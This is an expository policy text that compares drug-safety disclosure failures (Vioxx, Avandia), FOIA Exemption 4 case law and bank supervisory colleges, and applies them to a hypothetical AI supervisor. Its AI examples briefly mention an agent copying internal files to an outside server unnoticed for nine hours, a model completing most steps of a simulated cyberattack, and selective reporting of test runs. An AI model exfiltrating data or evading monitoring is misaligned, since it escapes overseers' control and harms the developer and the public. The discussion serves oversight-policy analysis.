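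The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in November 2000. The article gave heart attack rates only as percentages, based on 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. It counted heart attacks only up to a cutoff in February 2000, a month before the cutoff for stomach problems, and did not mention the difference. In the month between the two cutoffs, three more Vioxx patients and no naproxen patients had heart attacks.

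In December 2005, the journal's editors calculated how much the three heart attacks changed the results (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005, *Expression of Concern*). The ranges in the table show which values fit the data reasonably well. If a range includes 1, chance could explain the difference.

| | Heart attacks on Vioxx | Heart attacks on naproxen | Relative risk on Vioxx |
|---|---|---|---|
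| All patients, as published | 17 | 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) |
| All patients, with the missing three | 20 | 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Patients with no heart-related need for aspirin, as published | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| The same patients, with the missing three | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The last two rows matter most because the article had suggested that the extra risk was confined to the few patients who should have been taking aspirin to protect their hearts. All three missing heart attacks were among the other patients. The editors called the article's conclusion misleading, though even the full count for these other patients was too small to rule out chance.

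Merck's knowledge of the three heart attacks is fairly well documented. A memo of July 5, 2000, which lawyers obtained by subpoena, showed that at least two of the authors knew about them four and a half months before publication. The FDA also knew. Merck (2005) said it had disclosed the heart attacks to the agency in 2000 and presented them at a public FDA meeting in February 2001. Doctors could therefore have found the right number in the FDA's meeting papers, but not in the journal.

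Merck argued that it had set the cut-off date in advance and that the extra heart attacks did not materially change the conclusions. Setting a date in advance is normally good practice because it stops researchers from ending the count when the results suit them. But much of that protection is lost if they count benefits for longer than harms without telling readers, and the authors had plenty of time to add a sentence disclosing this. The Los Angeles Times' *Journal Slams Vioxx Study* (2005) reported that experts disagreed on how much the three cases mattered medically.

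The journal's editors were also open to criticism. In *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (2007), Krumholz, Ross and colleagues criticized Merck's handling of the trial. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, replied that the journal's editor had known the full count of heart attacks since August 2001. The editors explained that, until November 2005, they believed the trial's authors had learned of the heart attacks too late to include them.

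### The label change and the withdrawal

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The article presented the result as a benefit of naproxen. Naproxen does affect blood clotting somewhat as aspirin does, but the effect was probably too small to explain the difference. By the end of 2000, the available trials of Vioxx, taken together, showed about 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack. Nobody published that calculation until after Merck had withdrawn the drug.

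The FDA had seen a hint of the problem before it approved Vioxx. One of its reviews noted that blood clots seemed more frequent with Vioxx than with a placebo in six-week studies, though without a clear link to the dose. Krumholz and colleagues quoted that review in response to Mayer's letter, which said that the roughly 60 trials in Merck's application for approval, with about 10,000 patients, had shown no statistically significant increase in heart attacks and similar events.

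In April 2002 the FDA approved a new label that included VIGOR's heart attack results. By then the agency had known the full count for more than a year, but it had to negotiate the wording with Merck because it could not yet order a company to change a label.

Merck's APPROVe trial tested whether Vioxx could stop colon polyps from coming back. Among its 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 26 on a placebo. Because of these results, Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004. More than 80 million people had taken it by then. In *Failing the Public Health* (2004), the cardiologist Eric Topol argued that neither Merck nor the FDA had fulfilled its responsibilities.

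In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits, without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanor and pay $950 million in criminal and civil penalties. The crime was promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, so the plea did not resolve whether Merck had withheld safety data.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

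The lawsuits also exposed less familiar data from Merck's trials of whether Vioxx could treat or prevent Alzheimer's disease. In Protocol 091, Merck gave Vioxx or a placebo to 692 patients who probably had the disease, and in Protocol 078 to 1,457 patients with milder memory problems. Neither trial showed a benefit.

Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used court documents to compare Merck's internal analysis of deaths with the one it sent the FDA. Kronmal had worked as a paid expert for people suing Merck, while Psaty had not taken part in the litigation. They found two counts made three months apart:

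| Trial | Merck's internal count, April 2001 (Vioxx, placebo) | Count sent to the FDA, July 2001 (Vioxx, placebo) |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol 091 | 13, 3 | 14, 8 |
| Protocol 078 | 21, 9 | 15, 9 |
| Both | 34, 12 | 29, 17 |

The Vioxx and placebo groups were almost equal in size. In the internal count, nearly three times as many patients died on Vioxx as on placebo. In the version the FDA received, the ratio was about 1.7.

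For Protocol 078, the difference came from patients who had stopped taking their pills. Merck's statistician had used an "intention-to-treat" analysis, which counts everyone in the group they started in, whether or not they kept taking the drug. The July report included only deaths during treatment or within 14 days of the last dose. It would have left out a patient who felt ill on Vioxx, stopped taking it, and died of a heart attack three weeks later. The change removed six deaths from the Vioxx total and none from the placebo total.

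For Protocol 091, the July report instead included the three months after the trial ended, when patients were no longer taking their assigned pills. This increased the placebo total by five and the Vioxx total by one, which made the groups look more alike.

Both ways of counting have legitimate uses. Counting the months after people stop taking a drug dilutes the effect if the drug does harm only while they take it. But a count that ends soon after the last dose will miss harm that lasts, or harm to people who tend to quit the drug because of it. Psaty and Kronmal recommend always doing an intention-to-treat analysis of safety data, even when the trial's plan specifies the other kind. In these trials the plan had called for intention-to-treat, which makes Merck's choice harder to defend.

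The FDA noticed the extra deaths anyway. In December 2001 it asked Merck whether the trials' safety board and ethics committees knew about them, and whether these bodies thought Protocol 078 should continue. Merck replied that the differences were small and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It also disclosed that Protocol 078 had no safety board, and that Merck had not told the ethics committees because it saw no safety issue. But Merck had prepared slides for an internal meeting a month before the FDA's letter, covering these two trials and a third. The slides showed that the risk of death was about two and a half times as high on Vioxx, and that the probability of a difference that large arising by chance was about 1 in 1,000.

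The trial went on for about two more years, during which another 20 patients in the Vioxx group and 12 in the placebo group died. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat data in 2003, without detailed analysis. Before then, the FDA had enough information to ask the right question, but it accepted the company's answer when it could have stopped the trial with a clinical hold.

Doctors learned even less from the published articles. The 2004 article on Protocol 091 reported 11 deaths, nine of them in the Vioxx group, as unrelated to the drug. The 2005 article on Protocol 078, published after Vioxx had left the market, did mention 22 deaths among patients who had stopped treatment, 17 of them in the Vioxx group. Neither article included a test of whether the difference in deaths was likely to be due to chance, and both described Vioxx as well tolerated.

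In a statement, Merck called the claim that it had misrepresented the deaths "just plain wrong". In a longer reply to a Swedish medical journal, it said it had told the FDA in July 2001 that data on patients who had stopped treatment would come later, and had then supplied them. It attributed much of the difference in deaths to causes such as car accidents, infections and poisonings. Its other Vioxx trials had not found more deaths overall, and patients taking the drug in the Alzheimer's trials had no more cardiovascular events than those on the placebo.

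The FDA's letter supports Merck's claim that the July report had not entirely hidden the difference. The explanation about accidents is weaker, because in Kronmal's analysis of the complete data, 21 patients in the Vioxx group died of heart disease, against 6 in the placebo group. Merck may have believed that the result was a fluke, but the FDA was deciding whether a trial could safely continue, and it should have had the least reassuring analysis as well as the most reassuring one.

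### What GSK and the FDA knew about Avandia

The FDA approved Avandia (rosiglitazone) because it lowers blood sugar. The first trials were too small to show whether it also affected the risk of heart attacks, a common cause of death among people with diabetes.

In 1999 John Buse, a university diabetes specialist, warned the FDA and several medical conferences that Avandia might harm the heart. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Staff Report on GlaxoSmithKline and the Diabetes Drug Avandia* (2010), executives of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) complained to his university and threatened a lawsuit. GSK's head of research at the time denied trying to intimidate Buse.

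By 2006 GSK had combined 42 of its own trials and found that patients taking Avandia had about 31% more heart attacks and other events caused by poor blood flow to the heart. It sent this analysis to the FDA in August 2006. The FDA began its own review of the data but did not warn doctors for another nine months. It had some reason to be careful, since a large study of insurance records, done for GSK, had found no significant problem, and a false alarm could lead patients to stop a treatment they needed. Still, doctors were prescribing the drug without knowing that GSK and the FDA were investigating a possible risk.

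### The analysis that a public register made possible

The FDA issued its warning on May 21, 2007, the day a medical journal published an outside analysis, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007). The analysis also combined 42 trials, though not exactly the same ones. An unrelated lawsuit had made it possible. In 2004 New York's attorney general sued GSK over unpublished trials of its antidepressant Paxil in children, and the settlement required the company to post its trial results on a public website (Medical Xpress, 2010). Nissen and Wolski found 35 of their 42 trials through the website, and 26 of those 35 had not been published in a journal.

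They found 86 heart attacks among patients taking Avandia and 72 in the comparison groups. They estimated that the odds of a heart attack were 1.43 times as high on Avandia, with a range of 1.03 to 1.98. The estimated odds of death from heart disease and related causes were 1.64 times as high, with a range of 0.98 to 2.74, so chance could still explain the extra deaths.

Simply adding up the heart attacks would have hidden this result:

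| Trials | Heart attacks on Avandia | Heart attacks in comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| 40 smaller trials | 44 of 11,469 patients (0.38%) | 22 of 6,754 patients (0.33%) |
| DREAM | 15 of 2,635 (0.57%) | 9 of 2,634 (0.34%) |
| ADOPT | 27 of 1,456 (1.85%) | 41 of 2,895 (1.42%) |
| All patients added together | 86 of 15,560 (0.55%) | 72 of 12,283 (0.59%) |

The heart attack rate was higher on Avandia in every row except the last, where ADOPT reverses the result. That trial followed its patients for years, so more of them had heart attacks, and it put two-thirds of them in the comparison groups. Adding the patients from all the trials together therefore makes the comparison groups look less healthy than they were. Nissen and Wolski avoided this by comparing patients within each trial before combining the results. A regulator that received only the last row would have accurate numbers that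 wrongly suggested Avandia lowered the risk of heart attack.

They acknowledged weaknesses in their method. Most of the trials were not designed to study heart attacks and had no common definition of one. There were so few cases that reclassifying a handful could have changed the result. They also had to leave out six trials in which nobody had a heart attack or died of heart disease. Later in 2007, Diamond, Bax and Kaul showed that other reasonable ways of combining the trials gave smaller estimates that were not statistically significant.

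Data on individual patients would have helped, because they show when each heart attack happened and whether the same person later died. According to the Senate Finance Committee, Nissen had asked GSK for such data, but the company would provide them only if a GSK statistician did the analysis. Nissen refused in order to stay independent.

### The Senate report and the guilty plea

Senate staff reviewed more than 250,000 pages of documents from GSK, the FDA and others. They found that a scientist reviewing Nissen and Wolski's study for the journal, who was also a GSK consultant, had faxed GSK a copy weeks before publication. A GSK statistician checked the study and found "no statistical reason for disregarding the findings". On May 8, 2007, GSK's head of research, Moncef Slaoui, emailed colleagues that the FDA, Nissen and GSK had all reached comparable estimates of the increased risk, from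 30% to 43%.

GSK publicly attacked the study and pointed to its own large trials. It released interim results from one of them, RECORD, which was still testing Avandia's effects on the heart. But Senate staff found that GSK had known since at least 2004 that RECORD was too small to answer the question properly.

GSK accused the Senate committee's staff of cherry-picking from its documents. In *GlaxoSmithKline responds to US Senate Committee on Finance report on Avandia*, it rejected any allegation that it had concealed safety information. The emails are good evidence that GSK privately took the analysis more seriously than it admitted. But they don't show that GSK withheld its own pooled analysis from the FDA, which had received it the previous summer.

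The clearest proof of withholding is GSK's 2012 agreement to plead guilty to failing to report other Avandia safety data to the FDA. According to the Justice Department's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty and Pay $3 Billion to Resolve Fraud Allegations*, between 2001 and 2007 GSK left information about several studies out of reports that the FDA uses to check whether a drug is still safe. It had started two of the studies because European regulators were worried about the drug's effects on the heart. GSK paid a criminal fine of about $243 million for these omissions.

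The rest of the $3 billion covered other drugs and civil claims. It included $657 million to settle claims that GSK had made misleading statements to doctors about Avandia's safety. GSK settled those claims without any finding that it was liable.

### RECORD and the end of the restrictions

The evidence against Avandia got weaker over time. When Nissen and Wolski updated their analysis in *Rosiglitazone Revisited* (2010), the estimated increase in heart attacks fell from 43% to 28%, and the increase in deaths from heart disease almost disappeared. The RECORD trial, which finished in 2009, did not find more deaths or hospital stays from cardiovascular causes among patients on Avandia. But doctors and patients in the trial knew who was taking which drug, and an FDA reviewer found cases in which this might have affected how staff reported heart problems.

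In September 2010 the FDA restricted Avandia to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines, and Europe took it off the market. The FDA also made GSK pay for an independent review of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University used the patient records to reassess which patients had suffered a heart attack or stroke, or died of one. Their results closely matched the original ones. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in November 2013 and the rest in 2015.

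The Duke review largely settled whether RECORD's staff had miscounted, but the trial was too small to give a precise estimate of heart attack risk. The review estimated 13% more heart attacks on Avandia, with a range from 20% fewer to 59% more. That range includes both no effect and the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had first reported. The FDA stopped another large trial in 2010 because of the safety concerns, so nobody completed a trial that could have given a firm answer.

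GSK later gave outside researchers access to data on individual patients, which Wallach and colleagues analyzed in a 2020 *BMJ* paper. Patients taking Avandia had about 33% higher odds of a combined outcome of heart attack, heart failure and death from any cause. The increase was mostly due to heart failure, a risk that doctors already knew about. For heart attacks alone, the estimated increase was 17%, which could be due to chance. The patient data also included heart attacks that the published articles had left out.

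### Where the information stopped

The information did not always stop at the same place:

| Information | When the company had it | When the FDA had it | How doctors could learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three extra heart attacks in VIGOR | By July 2000 | 2000, according to Merck | An FDA meeting in February 2001 |
| Intention-to-treat count of deaths in the Alzheimer's trials | April 2001 | 2003 | Partial counts in 2004 and 2005, then court documents |
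| GSK's pooled analysis of Avandia | By 2006 | August 2006 | The FDA's warning in May 2007 |
| Avandia studies in GSK's guilty plea | 2001 to 2007 | Missing from required reports | No single public source |

A stricter duty to report would have helped with the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials and the studies in GSK's plea, but not with VIGOR or GSK's pooled analysis, which the FDA already had. In those cases, doctors needed either access to the data or a regulator willing to tell them sooner. The law now requires companies to post summary results from most trials, but these summaries can still leave out a great deal.

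In the Alzheimer's case, Merck reported the deaths but chose a count that made them look less worrying. A rule that only requires a company to file a report would not prevent this. The FDA could have judged the risk better if Merck had been obliged to send the analysis its own plan called for, every other analysis it had done of the same deaths, and the records of individual patients. Discarded AI test runs matter for the same reason, because a developer could report only the runs that look least worrying.

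Outside analysts are valuable partly because they have less reason to accept the company's explanation, but they have interests of their own. Kronmal and the critics of VIGOR had worked for people suing Merck, and Nissen ran trials for GSK's competitors, though he gave his consulting fees to charity. Open data make these conflicts less serious, because someone with the opposite interest can check the work, as Diamond and his colleagues did with Avandia.

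Avandia may not cause heart attacks. GSK still had to report the missing studies, because nobody could have known in 2001 whether it did, and a duty to report only proven harms would produce reports years too late. Fuller disclosure might also have helped GSK. The United States tightly restricted Avandia for three years, partly because outsiders did not trust the company's count, and an independent review restored some of that trust only after the drug's sales had suffered.

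## Freedom of information law and the protection of what companies submit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, including documents that companies sent it. Doctors who prescribed Vioxx or Avandia, for example, could have asked the FDA for its files. An agency has to release the records requested unless one of nine exemptions applies. Companies rely mostly on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Because this exemption protects a company's business rather than the public's safety, it fits some parts of an AI safety report poorly.

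### From the request to a lawsuit

An agency that receives a request must search for the records and decide within 20 working days whether to release them. It can take ten more in unusual cases, and many requests take much longer. If a record may contain confidential business information, the agency normally has to notify the company first, a step President Reagan introduced in 1987 with Executive Order 12600. The company gets a reasonable time to object. If the agency overrules the objection, it must explain why in writing and give the company some warning before the release.

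If a company ignores the notice, the agency will probably release its information. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organization, asked the Department of Labor for reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by type of job, sex and race. The department released the reports of every contractor that did not object, and withheld 16,755 reports submitted by 4,141 contractors that did. Objections also need evidence. The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4 describes a 2021 case in which a judge refused to rely on companies' objections, mainly because the companies had not sworn to them.

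If only part of a document is secret, the agency has to release whatever it can reasonably separate. A requester can appeal a refusal within the agency and then sue, and the agency has to prove to the judge that an exemption applies. The requester can sue where he or she lives or works, where the records are, or in Washington. The choice of court matters because appeals courts disagree about Exemption 4.

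A company can also sue to stop a release, which is called a reverse-FOIA suit. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), Chrysler tried to keep similar workforce reports from the public. The Supreme Court held that FOIA gives companies no right to secrecy, because its exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but don't require it to. The company must instead show under general administrative law that the agency's decision was unlawful or unreasonable. Judges usually review only the evidence the agency had, so a company should put its best evidence in its objection.

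### What Exemption 4 covers

Exemption 4 covers two kinds of information. The narrower kind is a trade secret, which the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) defines as a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make goods and results from innovation or substantial effort. According to the Justice Department's guide, courts have treated drug formulas and the amount of menthol in each brand of cigarette as trade secrets. They have not extended this protection to the performance of a car's airbags, which describes the finished product and not how the company makes it.

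Nearly all disputes concern the broader kind of information, which must be commercial or financial, come from a "person", and be privileged or confidential. Privileged information includes a company's request to its own lawyer for advice.

A "person" can be a company, a state or a foreign government, but not a federal agency. In 1969 a court held that the results of the Veterans Administration's hearing aid tests did not count as information obtained from a "person", because manufacturers had supplied only the devices, and officials had produced the results. But in 2004 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, protected inspectors' notes on the weight, color and sugar content of a company's raisins. If an AI supervisor tested a developer's model itself, a court could apply either ruling to the results.

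Courts have recently become stricter about what counts as commercial. In a 2023 case over the names of contractors that helped the government obtain an execution drug, the D.C. Circuit held that harm to a contractor's business was not enough by itself, because the information must be commercial in its own right. The Ninth Circuit limited the term in the workforce case, *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (Johnstone, 2025), to information that is made for sale or that describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Prices, customer lists and a product's safety record qualify.

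The workforce reports did not count as commercial information. Allied Universal, which sells security guards' time by the hour, argued that its number of guards showed how much it could sell. Johnstone found the connection too indirect, since sales also depended on things the reports left out, such as the guards' schedules and wages. The two sides later agreed on a release starting in February 2026, according to Seyfarth's *Federal Contractor EEO‑1 Reports Set for February Release After FOIA Litigation* (2026). By then much of the data was six to ten years old.

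### Three tests for "confidential"

FOIA doesn't define "confidential", and the courts have changed its meaning twice. In *National Parks v. Morton* (1974), a conservation group sought the financial records of companies that ran businesses in national parks. The D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if its release would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position.

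The same court added a second test in *Critical Mass v. NRC* (1992). An anti-nuclear group had requested the safety reports that INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, voluntarily shared with the NRC. The court kept the 1974 test for information that companies had to submit. Information they volunteered was protected if the company did not customarily make it public. Without this protection, INPO might have stopped sharing its reports. But the ruling meant that a report could lose protection just because the law had made it compulsory, which would have been awkward for any mandatory AI reporting system.

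The Supreme Court replaced both tests in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each of about 321,000 stores received in food stamps over five years. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the amounts, first citing a separate secrecy statute. When an appeals court held that the statute did not cover these figures, the department argued that releasing them would harm the stores' competitive position. The judge held a two-day trial and found the claimed harm too speculative.

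The department decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade group took over the case. It won 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "confidential" meant private or secret when Congress passed FOIA in 1966, and that nothing in the text required competitive harm. Information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy.

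A company must always have kept the information private, but the court's words "at least" left open whether it also needs an assurance of secrecy from the government. The issue didn't arise in the food stamp case because the department had long promised stores that it would keep the figures secret. Judges in Washington have since treated the lack of an assurance as one factor among several, while some judges elsewhere have assumed that a company needs an assurance.

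The Department of Justice's *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information* tells agencies to treat private information as confidential if the government said nothing either way. If the government said beforehand that it would publish the information, the company normally can't claim confidentiality. The government can also imply an assurance of confidentiality, for example through a long practice of keeping similar records secret, as the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* explains. A new AI supervisor would have no such practice, so it should state in its rules, before the first filing, which parts of filings it will keep private and which it will publish.

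### Foreseeable harm and the Trade Secrets Act

Justice Stephen Breyer, who disagreed with part of the 2019 ruling, worried that it would let officials and companies agree to keep almost anything secret. He wrote that FOIA "should not be unavailable whenever government and business wish it so". A 2016 amendment to the act gives some protection against this, because it lets an agency withhold information only if the agency reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure.

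In the leading case on how this amendment applies to Exemption 4, the journalist Charles Seife requested records about the FDA's accelerated approval of a muscular dystrophy drug made by Sarepta Therapeutics. He received more than 45,000 pages, some with redactions, according to Justia's *Seife v. FDA, et al* (2022). Seife conceded that the redacted material fell within Exemption 4 and argued only that its release would do no foreseeable harm. The appeals court in New York ruled against him. It held that the exemption protects the company's commercial and financial interests, so the agency must show likely harm to those interests.

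A California judge had taken a different view in 2019, reasoning that disclosure always does harm because it destroys the information's privacy. By that reasoning, an agency would always pass the test, and the amendment would add nothing to Exemption 4. The New York court's reading makes more sense, even though it brings back part of the harm test that the Supreme Court had just rejected.

Agencies may be able to avoid the question of harm by using the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that prohibits federal employees from disclosing companies' confidential business information unless another law authorizes it. Offenders can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their jobs. Before 2019, the D.C. Circuit held that the act covered everything in Exemption 4. If it still does, the act itself prohibits disclosing that information, so an agency never has to show harm to withhold it. The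 agency also can't choose to publish it for the public's benefit without separate legal authority, and a company can argue this in a reverse-FOIA suit.

But the 2019 ruling widened Exemption 4, and it is unclear whether the Trade Secrets Act widened with it. The Ninth Circuit left the question open in 2022 and again in 2025. Until a court settles it, companies can't be sure how much protection they have when an agency can't point to any likely harm from disclosure.

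### Stronger protections than Exemption 4

Congress and the president can protect reports more securely:

| Protection | What it covers | What the agency must show | Main limit for AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information from outside the federal government | That every element applies, and usually foreseeable harm | Incidents and officials' own findings may fall outside it |
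| Exemption 8 | Reports on banks by or for their supervisors, and related records | That the record relates to supervision, and foreseeable harm | Applies only to supervisors of financial institutions |
| Exemption 1 | Properly classified information | Damage to national security from disclosure | The government must own, produce or control the information |
| Exemption 3 | Whatever another statute requires or allows agencies to withhold | That the statute covers the record | Congress has to pass the statute |

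Bank supervisors rely on Exemption 8. Unlike Exemption 4, it covers what examiners write as well as what a bank submits, and it does not require the information to be commercial. In 1980 the D.C. Circuit applied the exemption even to examination reports on a bank that had closed. An AI supervisor could not use the exemption unless the law changed.

Classification suits a few highly dangerous details, such as how a model helped government testers plan a chemical attack, but it is a poor way to handle ordinary filings. Readers need security clearances, so the supervisor would struggle to discuss a classified finding with most of the developer's staff. The government also can't usually classify a company's research just because it is dangerous.

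Exemption 3 is the most flexible, because Congress can write a secrecy rule for one class of report. Since 2009, any new statute of this kind has had to mention the exemption explicitly. The wording also needs care. The secrecy statute in the food stamp case covered information that stores submitted, and the appeals court held that the payment figures had not come from the stores. An AI statute that protected only what "a developer submits" might fail to cover records that the supervisor copied from the developer's computers.

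The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is probably the best recent model. It will require companies in sectors such as energy and finance to report major cyber incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. The reports are exempt from FOIA and from state public records laws. Submitting a report doesn't waive a company's legal privileges, and people suing the company can't obtain the report. Regulators generally can't use information they got only from a report to penalize the company. A company that stays silent until CISA issues a subpoena gets much less protection, because CISA may pass the company's answers to prosecutors and regulators.

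These duties don't begin until CISA's final rule takes effect. The agency proposed a rule in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it, and moved its target to May 2026. Deciding who has to report and what counts as an incident takes much longer than making the reports secret, which Congress can do in one sentence.

### Deciding what to release from an AI developer's filing

Suppose Congress requires AI developers to file reports with a federal supervisor but adds no secrecy rule. A journalist requests one developer's latest filing. The developer objects to releasing any of it and swears that it keeps all the information in it private.

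The first page states that the developer used 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train its newest model. The supervisor could probably withhold this figure because competitors could use it to estimate what the model cost and how efficiently the developer trains. The figure is also somewhat like the amount of menthol in a cigarette. The journalist could reply that computing power, like a security company's number of guards, is only one of several things that determine what a company can sell. That argument would be stronger in the Ninth Circuit, where a journalist in San Francisco could sue. If the developer had already announced the figure, the supervisor would have to release it.

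The filing also includes the result of a safety test in which the model completed 14 of the 20 steps of a simulated cyberattack. If the developer sells the model or is about to, the score is commercial information because it is part of a product's safety record. The supervisor could withhold it if publication would probably reduce the developer's sales. The case for withholding it is weaker if the developer uses the model only internally, because the score doesn't describe anything for sale. Developers also publish many test results in system cards, so this developer would have to explain why it normally keeps this kind of score private.

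The transcript of the simulated attack, which is attached to the score, is the most dangerous part of the filing. Under Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, the supervisor would have to justify withholding it by citing harm to the developer's business, because the exemption doesn't cover the risk that a criminal might copy the attack. The supervisor might therefore have to classify the transcript, if the government had enough control over it to do so.

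The account of the incident, in which an AI agent copied internal files to an outside server and nobody noticed for nine hours, has the weakest protection. In 1998 a court ordered the release of records about medical emergencies on airline flights, reasoning that an event doesn't become commercial information just because it happens during a company's business. Nor does information become commercial just because its release would embarrass the company. The developer could cite *Critical Mass*, where the court accepted that INPO's safety reports were commercial because they could affect the fortunes of the companies that ran the plants, but that reasoning has been harder to rely on since the D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling. The supervisor should probably release what happened and when, but withhold customers' names and any description of how the developer builds its models. Judges have disagreed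 about whether a company's compliance program is commercial, so the account of how the developer fixed its monitoring may or may not be protected.

Finally, an engineer has attached a note objecting that managers dropped the hardest tasks before calculating the test score. The supervisor should remove the engineer's name under Exemption 6, which protects personal privacy, along with any details that would identify the engineer to colleagues. On a small team, this could be most of the note. The supervisor should treat the scores in the note like the rest of the test results. But the fact that managers overruled an employee is not commercial information, and the supervisor should release it if it can do so without identifying anyone. If the engineer had written to the supervisor secretly, the usual notice to the company could reveal who had complained, so officials would have to handle it carefully.

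The supervisor would find it harder to keep its own analysis of the filing private than a bank regulator would under bank law. The supervisor could withhold drafts that officials wrote before reaching a decision and passages that repeat the developer's confidential figures. Exemption 4 does not cover the final conclusions, because they come from the government.

Exemption 4 protects the compute figure reasonably well but the incident account poorly, which gives developers a reason to write vaguely about incidents, where they would be most tempted to do so. A statute should give detailed incident accounts more protection, while requiring the supervisor to publish the basic facts.

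### How protected filings can still get out

FOIA's exemptions apply only to requests from the public, so an agency can't use them to withhold anything from Congress. A congressional committee can publish what it obtains, as the Senate Finance Committee did with documents about the diabetes drug Avandia.

Freedom of information laws don't decide what companies must produce in lawsuits. Someone suing a developer could demand a copy of the filing from the developer, and the judge might allow it and only order the lawyers to keep the copy private. Bank supervisors can sometimes resist such demands by invoking the bank examination privilege, but an AI supervisor would need Congress or the courts to create a similar privilege. If the supervisor gives a copy to another agency, that agency may receive its own records requests, and a state agency would apply its state's public records law.

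A strict law can't stop a determined leaker. US law strictly protects tax returns, yet Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the tax agency, gave journalists the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy people. He received a five-year prison sentence in 2024, long after the records had become public. Hackers can also steal files from a regulator. Because of these risks, a supervisor should sometimes read the most sensitive material at the developer's office without taking a copy.

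### The case against broad secrecy

Secrecy can cost lives when it keeps a warning from the public. Manufacturers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about dangerous defects, but a statute restricts what the commission may say about a named product without first consulting its maker. In 2019 the commission accidentally sent *Consumer Reports* data that included manufacturers' names. The magazine linked the Rock 'n Play, an infant sleeper made by Fisher-Price, to at least 32 deaths, while a warning by the company and the commission a few days earlier had mentioned ten. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers that week.

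As in bank supervision, secrecy also shields the regulator from criticism, and it prevents the kind of outside analysis that Nissen and Wolski did of GSK's trials. The argument that publicity makes companies less candid is strongest for voluntary reports, such as INPO's. When the law requires a report and examiners can check it against the company's records, a vague answer is riskier for the company.

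The usual compromise is to keep the full report private and publish a summary. Nuclear licensees already do something similar when they give the NRC a second version of a document with the trade secrets removed. But a developer that writes its own summary could leave out the bad news, as drug companies did when they described the FDA's rejection letters. The supervisor should compare the summary with the full report before publishing it and have the power to correct it. The summary should also list the subjects it leaves out, so readers know what to ask about.

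Secrecy should also expire. Exemption 4 has no time limit, although harm from disclosure becomes harder to show as information gets older. A statute could end the protection after three years unless the developer proved that release would still do harm. By then, a compute figure or test score for a model the developer no longer uses would usually be safe to publish, but a description of how to steal its current models might not be.

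## Sharing confidential information between regulators and across borders

A report that one regulator passes to another comes under the second regulator's secrecy law, which may be weaker. The second regulator may also want it for another purpose, such as prosecuting the company that wrote it. A foreign government may have a political interest in the report or favor one of the company's competitors. So officials often keep information to themselves, as the SEC and the New York Fed did with Lehman Brothers. Largely because of one bank, bank supervisors have spent decades trying to make sharing routine.

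### BCCI

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972, and it spread to about 70 countries. Its holding company was in Luxembourg and its two main subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, but managers ran much of the business from London. Luxembourg's regulators were formally responsible for supervising the group but saw little of what it did. Until 1987 the two subsidiaries had different auditors, which made it easier to hide losses by moving them from one to the other. BCCI also secretly controlled a bank in Washington, through investors who had assured the Federal Reserve in 1981 that BCCI would not control it.

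In the late 1980s Luxembourg brought together supervisors from the UK, Switzerland, Spain and later other countries to discuss BCCI. But they were comparing accounts that BCCI had falsified, and none supervised the whole group effectively. In April 1990 the auditor Price Waterhouse reported that some transactions were false or deceitful. The Bank of England knew of this report but supported a rescue by BCCI's main shareholder, Abu Dhabi. Authorities did not close BCCI until July 5, 1991, after a fuller report described huge fraud. A US Senate report later criticized the Bank of England for keeping the fraud from the public for 15 months.

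In 1992 the Basel Committee responded to BCCI's collapse with minimum rules. One capable home authority must supervise the whole group and be able to get information from its foreign offices. Home and host authorities must both agree before a bank opens abroad, and a host may restrict or exclude a bank that doesn't meet these standards. BCCI's supervisors already met with each other, so the case better supports having a strong home supervisor than holding such meetings.

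### How a supervisory college works

A supervisory college is a standing group of the authorities from several countries that supervise the same international bank. The supervisor in the bank's home country chairs the college and oversees the bank as a whole, while host supervisors oversee its operations in their own countries. Many colleges have a small core group for the most important hosts and a larger group for the rest. Members can talk more candidly in a small group, but it may exclude the supervisor of a small country where the bank's subsidiary holds a large share of deposits, because the subsidiary is a minor part of the bank.

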